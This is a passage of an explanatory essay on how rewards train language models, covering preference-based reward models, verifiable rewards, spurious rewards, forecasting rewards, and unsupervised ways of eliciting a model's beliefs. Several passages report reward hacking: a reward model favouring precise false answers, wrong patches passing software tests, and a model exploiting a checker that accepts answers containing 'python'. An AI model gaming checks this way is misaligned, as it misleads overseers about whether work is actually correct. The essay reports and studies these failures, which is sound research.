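If 80% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the odds are 4 to 1, so the reward model's scores for the two replies should differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training lowers −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the rater's choice. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, so the reward model is also learning to predict people, in this case which reply they will prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write replies that get high scores.

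The score predicts which reply raters will prefer. Suppose someone asks for an obscure chemist's birthday, and one reply gives a precise but false date while the other is "I don't know." If most raters prefer the precise reply and never look up the date, the reward model correctly predicts their preference by scoring that reply higher. The formula also uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities. A high score may therefore just mean that a reply is the better of two bad ones.

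#### Automatic checks

A program can score a model's reply to a mathematics problem by extracting the final answer, comparing it with an answer key, and giving a reward of 1 or 0. It can also run code against tests, or pass a formal proof to a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. Researchers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

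The reward tracks whether the text passes the check, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how the two differ. Programs that compare mathematical answers rarely accept a wrong one, but they reject about 7% to 14% of right ones, for example because a model wrote "0.5" and the key has "1/2". One exception accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so 10,001 would earn full reward when the correct answer was 10,000. Software tests let errors through more often. On 28.5% of a sample of repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong and still passed.

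Random mistakes by a checker do little harm. If it accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *b* of right ones, the average reward is 1 − *a* − *b* higher for a right answer than for a wrong one. When both are 40%, the gap is 0.2, which still favours right answers. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards.

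Checker mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In another experiment, the checker for some arithmetic problems also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker.

#### Measured outcomes

A program can also compute a reward from something that happens after the model acts, such as a change in a user's heart rate. The reward then depends on an instrument's reading, and it can be high by luck. For example, a health assistant might tell a user that a copper bracelet lowers the heart rate. If the user buys one and takes up walking in the same week, their heart rate falls and the false advice earns a reward. Averaging over many users would remove the effect of luck, unless people who buy bracelets also tend to take up walking.

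### Silver and Sutton's case for measuring consequences

Silver and Sutton compare an expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it with a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty. Both give opinions, but only the eater's is a consequence of the recipe, which makes it what Silver and Sutton call a grounded reward.

Silver and Sutton argue that judging in advance limits what a system can achieve, because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate. They suggest that a system trained 5,000 years ago to match expert answers might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Raters of the time would have rewarded both. People got beyond these ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think that a system cut off from experiments will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

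How low the ceiling is depends on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that many things are much easier to check than to do. A layperson can tell whether a website works without being able to build one, so raters can reward work better than their own if they can recognise it. The essay's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. One of its hard cases is judging a diet of only bison and broccoli. An expert's opinion of the diet may be wrong, which supports Silver and Sutton's argument, but measuring whether it helps people would take years.

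Collecting measured outcomes can also damage equipment. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion between Silver and two particle physicists. One of the physicists, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, helps control the magnets that steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider. A system could in principle learn this job by trial and error, but one bad error would melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that trial and error suits areas where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes a big one.

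Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to each user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. This is sensible, but it makes the reward depend on human judgement again, and a user who mistakes exhaustion for fitness will make the reward less accurate.

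### Sutton's account of discovery

In a June 2026 talk, Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A system produces different options, tests them, and keeps the ones that work, as evolution and scientists do. Sutton said a model that only generates text produces plenty of variation, but without a test its good new ideas are lost among the bad ones.

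This resembles the verification principle that Sutton proposed in 2001, but it is more favourable to language models. He listed several systems that he considers capable of true discovery, including AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal proofs, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Claude Code, a language model proposes a program, a computer runs it, and the tests pass or fail. The lasting result is usually the working program, not a change in the model's weights, so Sutton seems to allow that a system can make discoveries even if its network stays fixed.

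He also listed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned mainly from structures that scientists had already measured, with no trial and error of its own. Including it is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for experience, though it fits Sutton's older view that predictions get their ground truth from what people observe.

A person can also supply the evaluation. Sutton said that someone who picks the best of several generated images completes the process of discovery. If so, a base model could make discoveries with a careful reader, though not alone.

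### Why learning from reward needs a starting point

Reward can only select among outputs the model produces, which is why Patel thinks that learning from reward needs the prior from pretraining. Developers have used reward to train models that win gold medals in mathematics and write whole applications, and he thinks nobody could have done this starting from an untrained network.

The arithmetic supports his claim. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or a hundred if p is one in a hundred. If p is one in a billion, a million attempts would have only a 0.1% chance of earning any reward, and at one attempt per second the average wait would be 32 years. An untrained network's chance is far lower still. If it picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing one particular 20-token answer is about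 1 in 10⁹⁴.

Common training methods make the shortage worse. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a program samples a group of answers to one problem and gives each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38, so training makes the right answer more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when all the answers fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. About 8% of groups of eight contain a right answer when the success rate is one in a hundred, but only one group in 125 million does when the rate is one in a billion.

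Even a successful attempt provides little information. A reward of 1 or 0 supplies at most one bit per attempt on average, and only 0.08 bits at a 1% success rate. Patel notes that one attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the program scores the network on every token.

The best counterexample comes from Go. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo on human games before it improved through play, while AlphaZero started from random moves. Both became stronger than any person, and AlphaZero was the stronger of the two. Patel concludes that human data was unnecessary for Go but did no great harm.

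But Go has an unusual advantage because one player wins even when both are unskilled, so AlphaZero had rewards to learn from in its first games. If two untrained networks try to prove a theorem, both fail. So AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, as Silver and Sutton report, and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Starting from human data can also limit a system when rewards are plentiful. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits common in its training data and others rare, and then rewarded it for correct answers. The range of images it could classify within several attempts shrank, while a network that began with random weights showed no such loss. A random guess among ten digits is right a tenth of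 the time, so the second network could earn rewards from the start. AlphaZero and the digit experiment show that a system can do without a prior when success is common, but they give no reason to expect the same for proofs or software.

### Does reward teach a model anything new?

If reward can strengthen only what a model already does, all the ability may come from pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved within k attempts if at least one passed the check.

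Models trained with reward did better on a single attempt than the base models they started from, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In a separate training run, average success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts steadily fell.

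Training with a reward signal can raise a model's average success on one attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average success on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

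The base model could have reached some correct answers by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest problems the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases from the 2024 examination, at least one attempt had valid reasoning.

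They concluded that the training they studied finds solutions a base model could already reach. Later work has narrowed that conclusion. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that, for a model with a trillion weights, success within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while success on a single attempt kept improving. Cai and colleagues raised success within 256 attempts by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. However, they also added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of each model's ability, so the reward may not explain the whole gain.

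Reward training seems able to teach a model new combinations of skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as f and g, but never saw f(g(x)). Reward training then helped them learn the combination and transfer the skill to new settings. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that when a model lacked the component skills, reward only made familiar answers more frequent.

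Training with a reward can improve a model's answers by changing very few tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a base model that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on one attempt with a reward-trained version that solved 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's next token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised the rate from 10.0% to 13.2%.

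Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the improvement by sharpening the base model, that is, by concentrating its probabilities on the continuations it already rated most likely, but this brought no consistent gain on these problems. The trained model had learned to make a few choices that the base model usually would not, so "sharpening" is too simple a description of what training did. Still, the base model could write the other 96% of each solution when given those choices.

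Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the findings. In their experiments, training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did more to extend what a model could solve, but if it went on too long, the model lost the ability to solve easier ones. These losses can hide the gains in a familiar field such as school mathematics, whereas a model has fewer existing skills to lose in an unfamiliar field.

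The claim that "the base model could already do it" means something only with a limit on attempts, as Yue and colleagues recognise. Without a limit it is trivially true, because a base model gives some probability to nearly every string of text, including proofs that nobody has found, and would eventually write them all. A success rate of one in a hundred attempts is a reasonable sign of ability, unlike a rate of one in 10⁹⁴.

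### When random rewards work

If reward draws out abilities that a model already has, the reward might not need to be correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo.

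Shao and colleagues traced the gain to a detail of the training method, which limits how far one update can usefully change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token at 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be above 100%, but the limit on decreases still applies. A token at 1% can reach both limits. Random increases and decreases therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. This model often worked through problems in computer code without running it, which usually led to right answers, and the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90%.

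Other researchers suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains on the Qwen model but not on a Llama model, and attributed them to contaminated training data. According to Gupta and Joshi's review, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for the Llama model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that many reported gains, including those from random rewards, were measured against understated scores for the original models. An awkward prompt can lower a model's initial score, and training can then raise it without improving the model's mathematics.

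*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposed a different explanation, that random rewards harm accurate models less because those models produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that this explanation is incomplete. They took two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. The test problems were newly generated, so contamination can't fully explain the result either.

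The starting model also matters when the rewards are correct. Two copies of OLMo that both started at 3.5% on arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. Mao and colleagues conclude that a model can hold abilities that its current score doesn't show, and that its response to training can help reveal them. Their most striking gains from random rewards call for caution because they come from the best of 16 or 32 runs, and picking the best run by its test score uses the right answers.

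Researchers had not agreed on the cause by late 2026, and Gupta and Joshi list the dispute as open. Whatever the cause, a model can't have learned which answers were right from a random number, so a real gain must draw on something the model already had.

### Forecasts scored against events

Forecasting questions are answered by events, whereas mathematics problems come with answer keys that people wrote. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. This is the Brier score with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

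GRPO, the usual training method, distorted this reward. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and a model produces two forecasts, 90% and 92%. If the event happens, 92% scores better by 0.0036, and if it doesn't, 92% scores worse by 0.0364. On average 90% scores better, as it should. But GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which in a group of two always turns them into +1 and −1. The forecast of 92% then gets +1 nine times in ten, and training pushes the model towards certainty. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, a model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, often at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

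The study's best system averaged seven forecasts from one model, which had been trained with a different method on 10,000 market questions and 100,000 program-generated ones. On 1,265 later questions, the system's average penalty was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the model before this training, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1, and 0.151 for the market price. Several of the researchers work at the forecasting company Lightning Rod, but the improvement over the starting model was clear. That model had already been post-trained, so the experiment shows what real outcomes can add to a capable system but doesn't test what they could do alone.

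In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for its own evidence during training, so that the reward could also improve its searches. The model scored 0.254 on 265 questions, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about 5% of the cost. If the two studies score forecasts in the same way, answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than either model, so these questions were either very hard or poorly suited to the models.

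*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to what Sutton asked for. Every day its software collects new questions, records a language model's predictions, looks up the outcomes once they are known, and updates the model's weights. By the test Sutton gave Patel, this language model makes predictions in the substantive sense.

A model that forecasts an election has no effect on the result, so its reward does not depend on causing any outcome. The reward is a score for the prediction, and by Sutton's own account prediction needs no reward. Reward is useful here mainly because it can train the searching and reasoning that come before the forecast, since nobody has correct examples of those steps for the model to copy.

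### What a proof checker adds

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

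That makes about 325 papers with code and nearly 400 without. A reader of an ordinary proof has to follow each step and can easily miss a plus sign that should be a minus. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof that depends on a wrong sign will not pass. Nobody has to trust the model or stay alert through hundreds of pages to check the papers with code, but a mistake in one of the others remains until a reader finds it.

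Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means what the mathematician intended. A model could prove any claim about even primes greater than 2, because there are none. If the statement itself contained the wrong sign, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that found thousands of possible faults, some of which made a problem trivial and others impossible.

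The manuscripts partly support Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the empirical world. A proof checker can determine at any time, with little compute, whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, whereas an election forecast can't be checked until after the vote. But in both cases the model can be wrong about a fact that doesn't depend on the program that checks it.

### Whether reward makes anything true

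Training with any reward makes rewarded outputs more likely and others less likely. The more closely the reward matches the facts, the more information it adds about what is true. For example, a reward based on a correct answer key shows which sums are right, and one based on an election result shows which forecasts were close. A random reward adds no information about the problems, although training with it can show what a model was already able to do.

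Reward can create a standard of success, just as the rules of chess made some moves winning moves. When the faulty arithmetic checker accepted wrong answers that contained "python", writing "python" became the right thing to do in Sutton's sense, because it got the reward. The correct answers to the sums didn't change. Reward can therefore make an action successful, but it can't make a statement about arithmetic or the weather true.

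This is a problem for Sutton's suggestion that prior knowledge requires a reward. Suppose a base model solves a certain problem once in a hundred attempts, and on Tuesday its developers decide to train it with an answer checker. By his test, the model had no prior knowledge of how to solve the problem on Monday but has some on Tuesday, even though its weights haven't changed. He could reply that a tendency counts as knowledge only relative to a goal, just as a piece of metal becomes the right key when someone builds a lock it fits. That use of the word is consistent, but it makes a model's prior knowledge depend on its developers' plans.

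## Can beliefs be tested when no answer is available?

To compute a reward, a program needs a way to check an answer, such as an answer key, a proof checker or an election result. Many questions have no such check, because the event is decades away, the records were destroyed, or the problem is too hard for any person to judge. Researchers have found several ways to test beliefs in these cases, and nearly all of them compare answers with other answers.

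### Forecasts that contradict each other

Suppose a forecaster gives a claim a 70% probability and its negation 50%. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether the claim is true. This check doesn't show which probability is wrong, and both may be. An opponent could exploit the error by selling the forecaster a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, and another that pays $1 if it is false for 50 cents. The forecaster would spend $1.20 and get back $1 either way.

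*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten such checks. One compares the probabilities a model gives to an event and its negation, another rewords the same question, and a third tests conditional probabilities. For example, a model that gives a 50% chance of rain, and a 40% chance that a match will be cancelled if it rains, should give a 20% chance that it will rain and the match will be cancelled.

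Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by the largest profit a trader could guarantee from it. In their imaginary market, a trader who moves a probability from q to p receives ln(p/q) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) if it doesn't. Suppose a model gives a claim 70% and its negation 50%, and the trader moves these to p and 1 − p. The trader receives a total of ln(p²/0.35) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p)²/0.15) if it is false. The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, at p = 0.604, where it is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly the score for 50% and 60%. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting sites.

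The researchers chose questions about events later than the models' training data whose outcomes were already known, so they could also score each forecaster's accuracy. On questions from forecasting sites, inconsistency on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so models that contradicted themselves more also tended to forecast worse. On questions written from news articles, the correlation was 0.71. The negation check was much less dependable, with correlations of 0.60 on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 on the news questions. All ten checks together gave 0.62 and 0.49. Part of the relationship only reflects that better models do better at most things. Error rates on a general academic exam also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The study also compared only a small number of models.

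Making a model more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues wrote a program that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to make them more consistent. The forecasts improved on the check that the program used, but not reliably on other checks or against real events. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. The researchers also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. Failing these checks can show today that a forecaster is inconsistent, but passing them is much weaker evidence that it is accurate.

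### Asking people what others will say

A majority vote can go wrong when the people who know the answer are outnumbered. Suppose a crowd is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, suggest also asking each person to predict how the others will answer. If people predict on average that 75% will say yes, then "no" has 35% of the vote against a predicted 25%. Their rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than predicted, which here is "no".

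This works because an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. People who are unsure whether it is true will predict a vote somewhere in between, which is too low if the answer is true and too high if it is false. For example, 90% of people might say yes if Philadelphia really were the capital, but only 65% as things are, because some have heard of Harrisburg. People who know both figures, but not which situation they are in, would predict something between the two, so their average prediction would be higher than the actual 65%.

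Asking people how confident they are would not be enough. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical questions answered by respondents who reason perfectly.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
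| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two cases have identical votes and confidence levels but different right answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right. The predictions differ between the cases, so they can be used to tell them apart.

In experiments with 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the rule little information to use. For artworks, a majority vote could be less accurate than the individual voters. An average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a panel's majority was right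 only 10% of the time. Each professional had reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted the same assumption once for each person.

The proof assumes a very large crowd of people who share a prior, reason by Bayes' theorem and know how the vote would split in each possible situation. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent given the truth. Real people don't fully meet these conditions, but the rule can still work when some of them fail. For example, people who have no idea how others will vote and guess 50% only pull the result back towards the majority's answer. It is much more important that the truth makes some difference to the votes. If everyone had learned geography from the same faulty atlas, everyone would say yes and expect everyone else to say yes, and no answer would be surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the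 rule finds the answer best supported by the available evidence.

### A market that settles itself

Ordinary prediction markets need an outcome before they can pay anyone. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that uses the last forecast instead. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts and announce a probability. After each announcement there is a small chance that the market closes. If the last forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the probability from q to p receives

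r ln(p/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If Ben moves the market from 50% to 70%, he gains about 0.17 when the last forecast is 80% and loses about 0.17 when it is 40%.

Ben doesn't know what the last forecaster will think, but he knows that this person will have seen his forecast and more evidence. If Ben's credence is 70% and he expects everyone after him to be honest, his best guess for the last forecast is also 70%. If he expected later evidence to raise the forecast on average, his own credence should already be higher.

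A forecaster might still be tempted to exaggerate, because the formula pays more when two people agree on a confident forecast than on one close to 50%. He would profit, for example, if he could persuade the last forecaster to say 95%. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay a flat fee to the forecasters nearest the end and score only those early enough for later evidence to outweigh their influence. They prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying while everyone else is honest.

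The assumptions, which resemble those behind the surprisingly popular rule, are that forecasters share a prior, reason perfectly, care only about their average winnings and have evidence that is independent once the truth is fixed. Each forecaster's evidence must also be informative but not overwhelming. Even then, honesty is not the only equilibrium. Everyone could repeat the same number, and all the scored forecasters would get nothing because nobody improved on anyone else's forecast. Everyone could also swap the meanings of yes and no, and the market would settle on the wrong answer. Srinivasan and colleagues think these outcomes are less plausible, but they call for experiments and report that tests of related schemes have had mixed results.

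### Drawing answers out of a model

A language model may write a popular falsehood even if something inside it distinguishes that falsehood from the truth. Researchers have tried to find the distinction without telling the model or the probe any answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced an influential early method, contrast-consistent search. A program writes out each question twice, once with "Yes" as the answer and once with "No", and records the network's internal activity for both. It then trains a probe to turn the two records into probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by reducing

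(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty, since a probe could otherwise avoid any penalty by giving 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29, while 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can bring this loss to zero without tracking truth. The questions can be split into two groups in any way, for instance by whether they have an odd or even number of letters. A probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other, has zero loss because it is perfectly consistent and decisive.

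The theorem shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them, so the researchers ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews that the probe was supposed to sort into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly separated the reviews by the added word. When the text instead included the opinion of someone called Alice on each film, the probes tracked her opinion rather than the review's.

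A better method could presumably ignore an irrelevant word like "banana". Other people's opinions are a more serious problem, because representing what different people believe should help a network predict human writing, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. The evidence for this problem is less direct. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have detected only whether the same word appeared twice, not Alice's beliefs.

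#### Labels that make sense together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much better results by having a base model label a whole set of examples at once. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for the labels with the highest value of

α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

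where α is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels mark the correct solutions "true" and the others "false", a model that recognises correct arithmetic can predict each label from the rest. If someone assigned the labels at random, there would be no pattern to predict. Marking everything "true" would also be easy to predict, so the method subtracts points for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to one problem. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises others one at a time.

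The researchers trained Llama base models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. The table gives the percentage of new examples that each model judged correctly.

| Task | Trained on the model's own labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (answer key) |
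| Is this claim true, or a misconception? | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 (answer key) |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (one person's label each) |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (authors' own reports) |

Contrast-consistent search scored only 67% and 63% on the first two tasks. People were right on about 60% of the blog posts, so the method elicited an ability that the model could not have learned from human labels.

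These models had no post-training before the experiment, and nobody gave them right answers or a grounded reward. If they could still label true claims and misconceptions almost as usefully as an answer key, pretraining must already have given them most of what they needed to tell the two apart. Llama's training text may have included the test questions and answers. Wen and colleagues could not rule this out because that text is not public, but they point out that the method also worked on Anthropic's own unpublished data. There they used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure agreement with that model.

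The method fails when people want a distinction that the model wouldn't naturally draw. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which poem was better, and its labels were no better than chance. People therefore still have to specify what they want and check that the model has understood it. The formula also gives no reason to prefer the truth where it differs from "what most educated people believe", because labels can be predicted from either concept.

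*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It treats several such methods as searches for the behaviour that is jointly most probable under the pretrained model, and proves that they succeed when that model's prior approximates the process that produced the data well. If the prior is bad, the model would become more coherent but not more accurate.

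### Training on the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model's agreement with itself as a reward. The model answers a question 64 times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforcement learning rewards the replies that match it. On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the success rate of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The same model also improved when other researchers gave it random rewards, so its gains are hard to interpret. But models from other families improved too, with Llama-3.1-8B going from 48.6% to 63.7% on the MATH-500 problems. A few scores fell, including the Qwen model's on a set of graduate-level science questions, which dropped from 29.1% to 27.7%.

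Whether a vote helps depends on where the model starts. Take a yes-or-no question and five independent answers, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 68%.

If each answer has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 32%. With 101 answers, the two figures become about 98% and 2%. Voting therefore makes a model more accurate if its answers are usually right, and less accurate if they are usually wrong.

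Voting tolerates more errors when a question has many possible answers. A correct answer that appears in 40% of attempts will easily win if the other attempts are spread across a dozen different mistakes. The vote fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this happens especially on complex problems, and that the vote then discards correct minority answers. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, so *Learning on the Job* (2025) could not use it on programming tasks.

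Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than their own initial majority votes, even though they learned only from their votes. This was possible because the program takes a new vote at every stage, so the labels improve as the model does. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the same process can reinforce errors, because a popular wrong answer earns rewards that make it more popular. It recommends checking answers with outside tools, which restores some of the ground truth that the method was meant to do without. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead monitors warning signs, such as the leading answer's share of the vote and how often the leading answer changes.

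*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors such signs can reveal. A vote can be wrong because a small sample happened to favour an answer the model doesn't usually give, or because the model's usual answer is wrong. More samples quickly remove the first kind of error but not the second. A split vote suggests that the result might change with another sample, so the paper's training method makes more cautious updates when votes are split. It matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. But a confidently wrong model produces the same lopsided vote as a confidently right one, and Wang and colleagues conclude that in general only outside supervision can distinguish them.

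### Betting on unproved mathematics

Mathematicians often have credences about claims that nobody has proved. Strictly speaking, most of these credences violate the laws of probability. A theorem follows from the axioms in every possible case, so a perfectly coherent reasoner would give it 100% even before anyone has found a proof. Someone who gives a conjecture 80% is therefore incoherent if it has either a proof or a disproof.

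*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet. Its algorithm gives a probability to every statement of arithmetic and revises it as a theorem prover works through more proofs. The standard treats these probabilities as prices in an imaginary market and requires that no trader who chooses bets efficiently can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

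Suppose a long computation produces a series of 0s and 1s, and every third digit is a 1. If the algorithm kept pricing those digits at 50%, a trader who had noticed the pattern could profit repeatedly. The prices must therefore come to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone could run the computation far enough to check those digits. If the digits look random and 30% of them are 1s, the prices must settle at around 30%. Each price is a credence about something nobody has checked yet, and later results constrain the series of prices as a whole.

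The axioms can neither prove nor disprove some statements. On the usual view, such a statement about whole numbers is still true or false, but a market that paid out only on proofs would price both the statement and its negation near zero. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh explain that logical induction avoids this by valuing a trader's tickets under every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs so far. Each assignment makes either the ticket on the statement or the ticket on its negation worth a dollar, but not both, so the pair is worth a dollar even if neither ticket ever pays.

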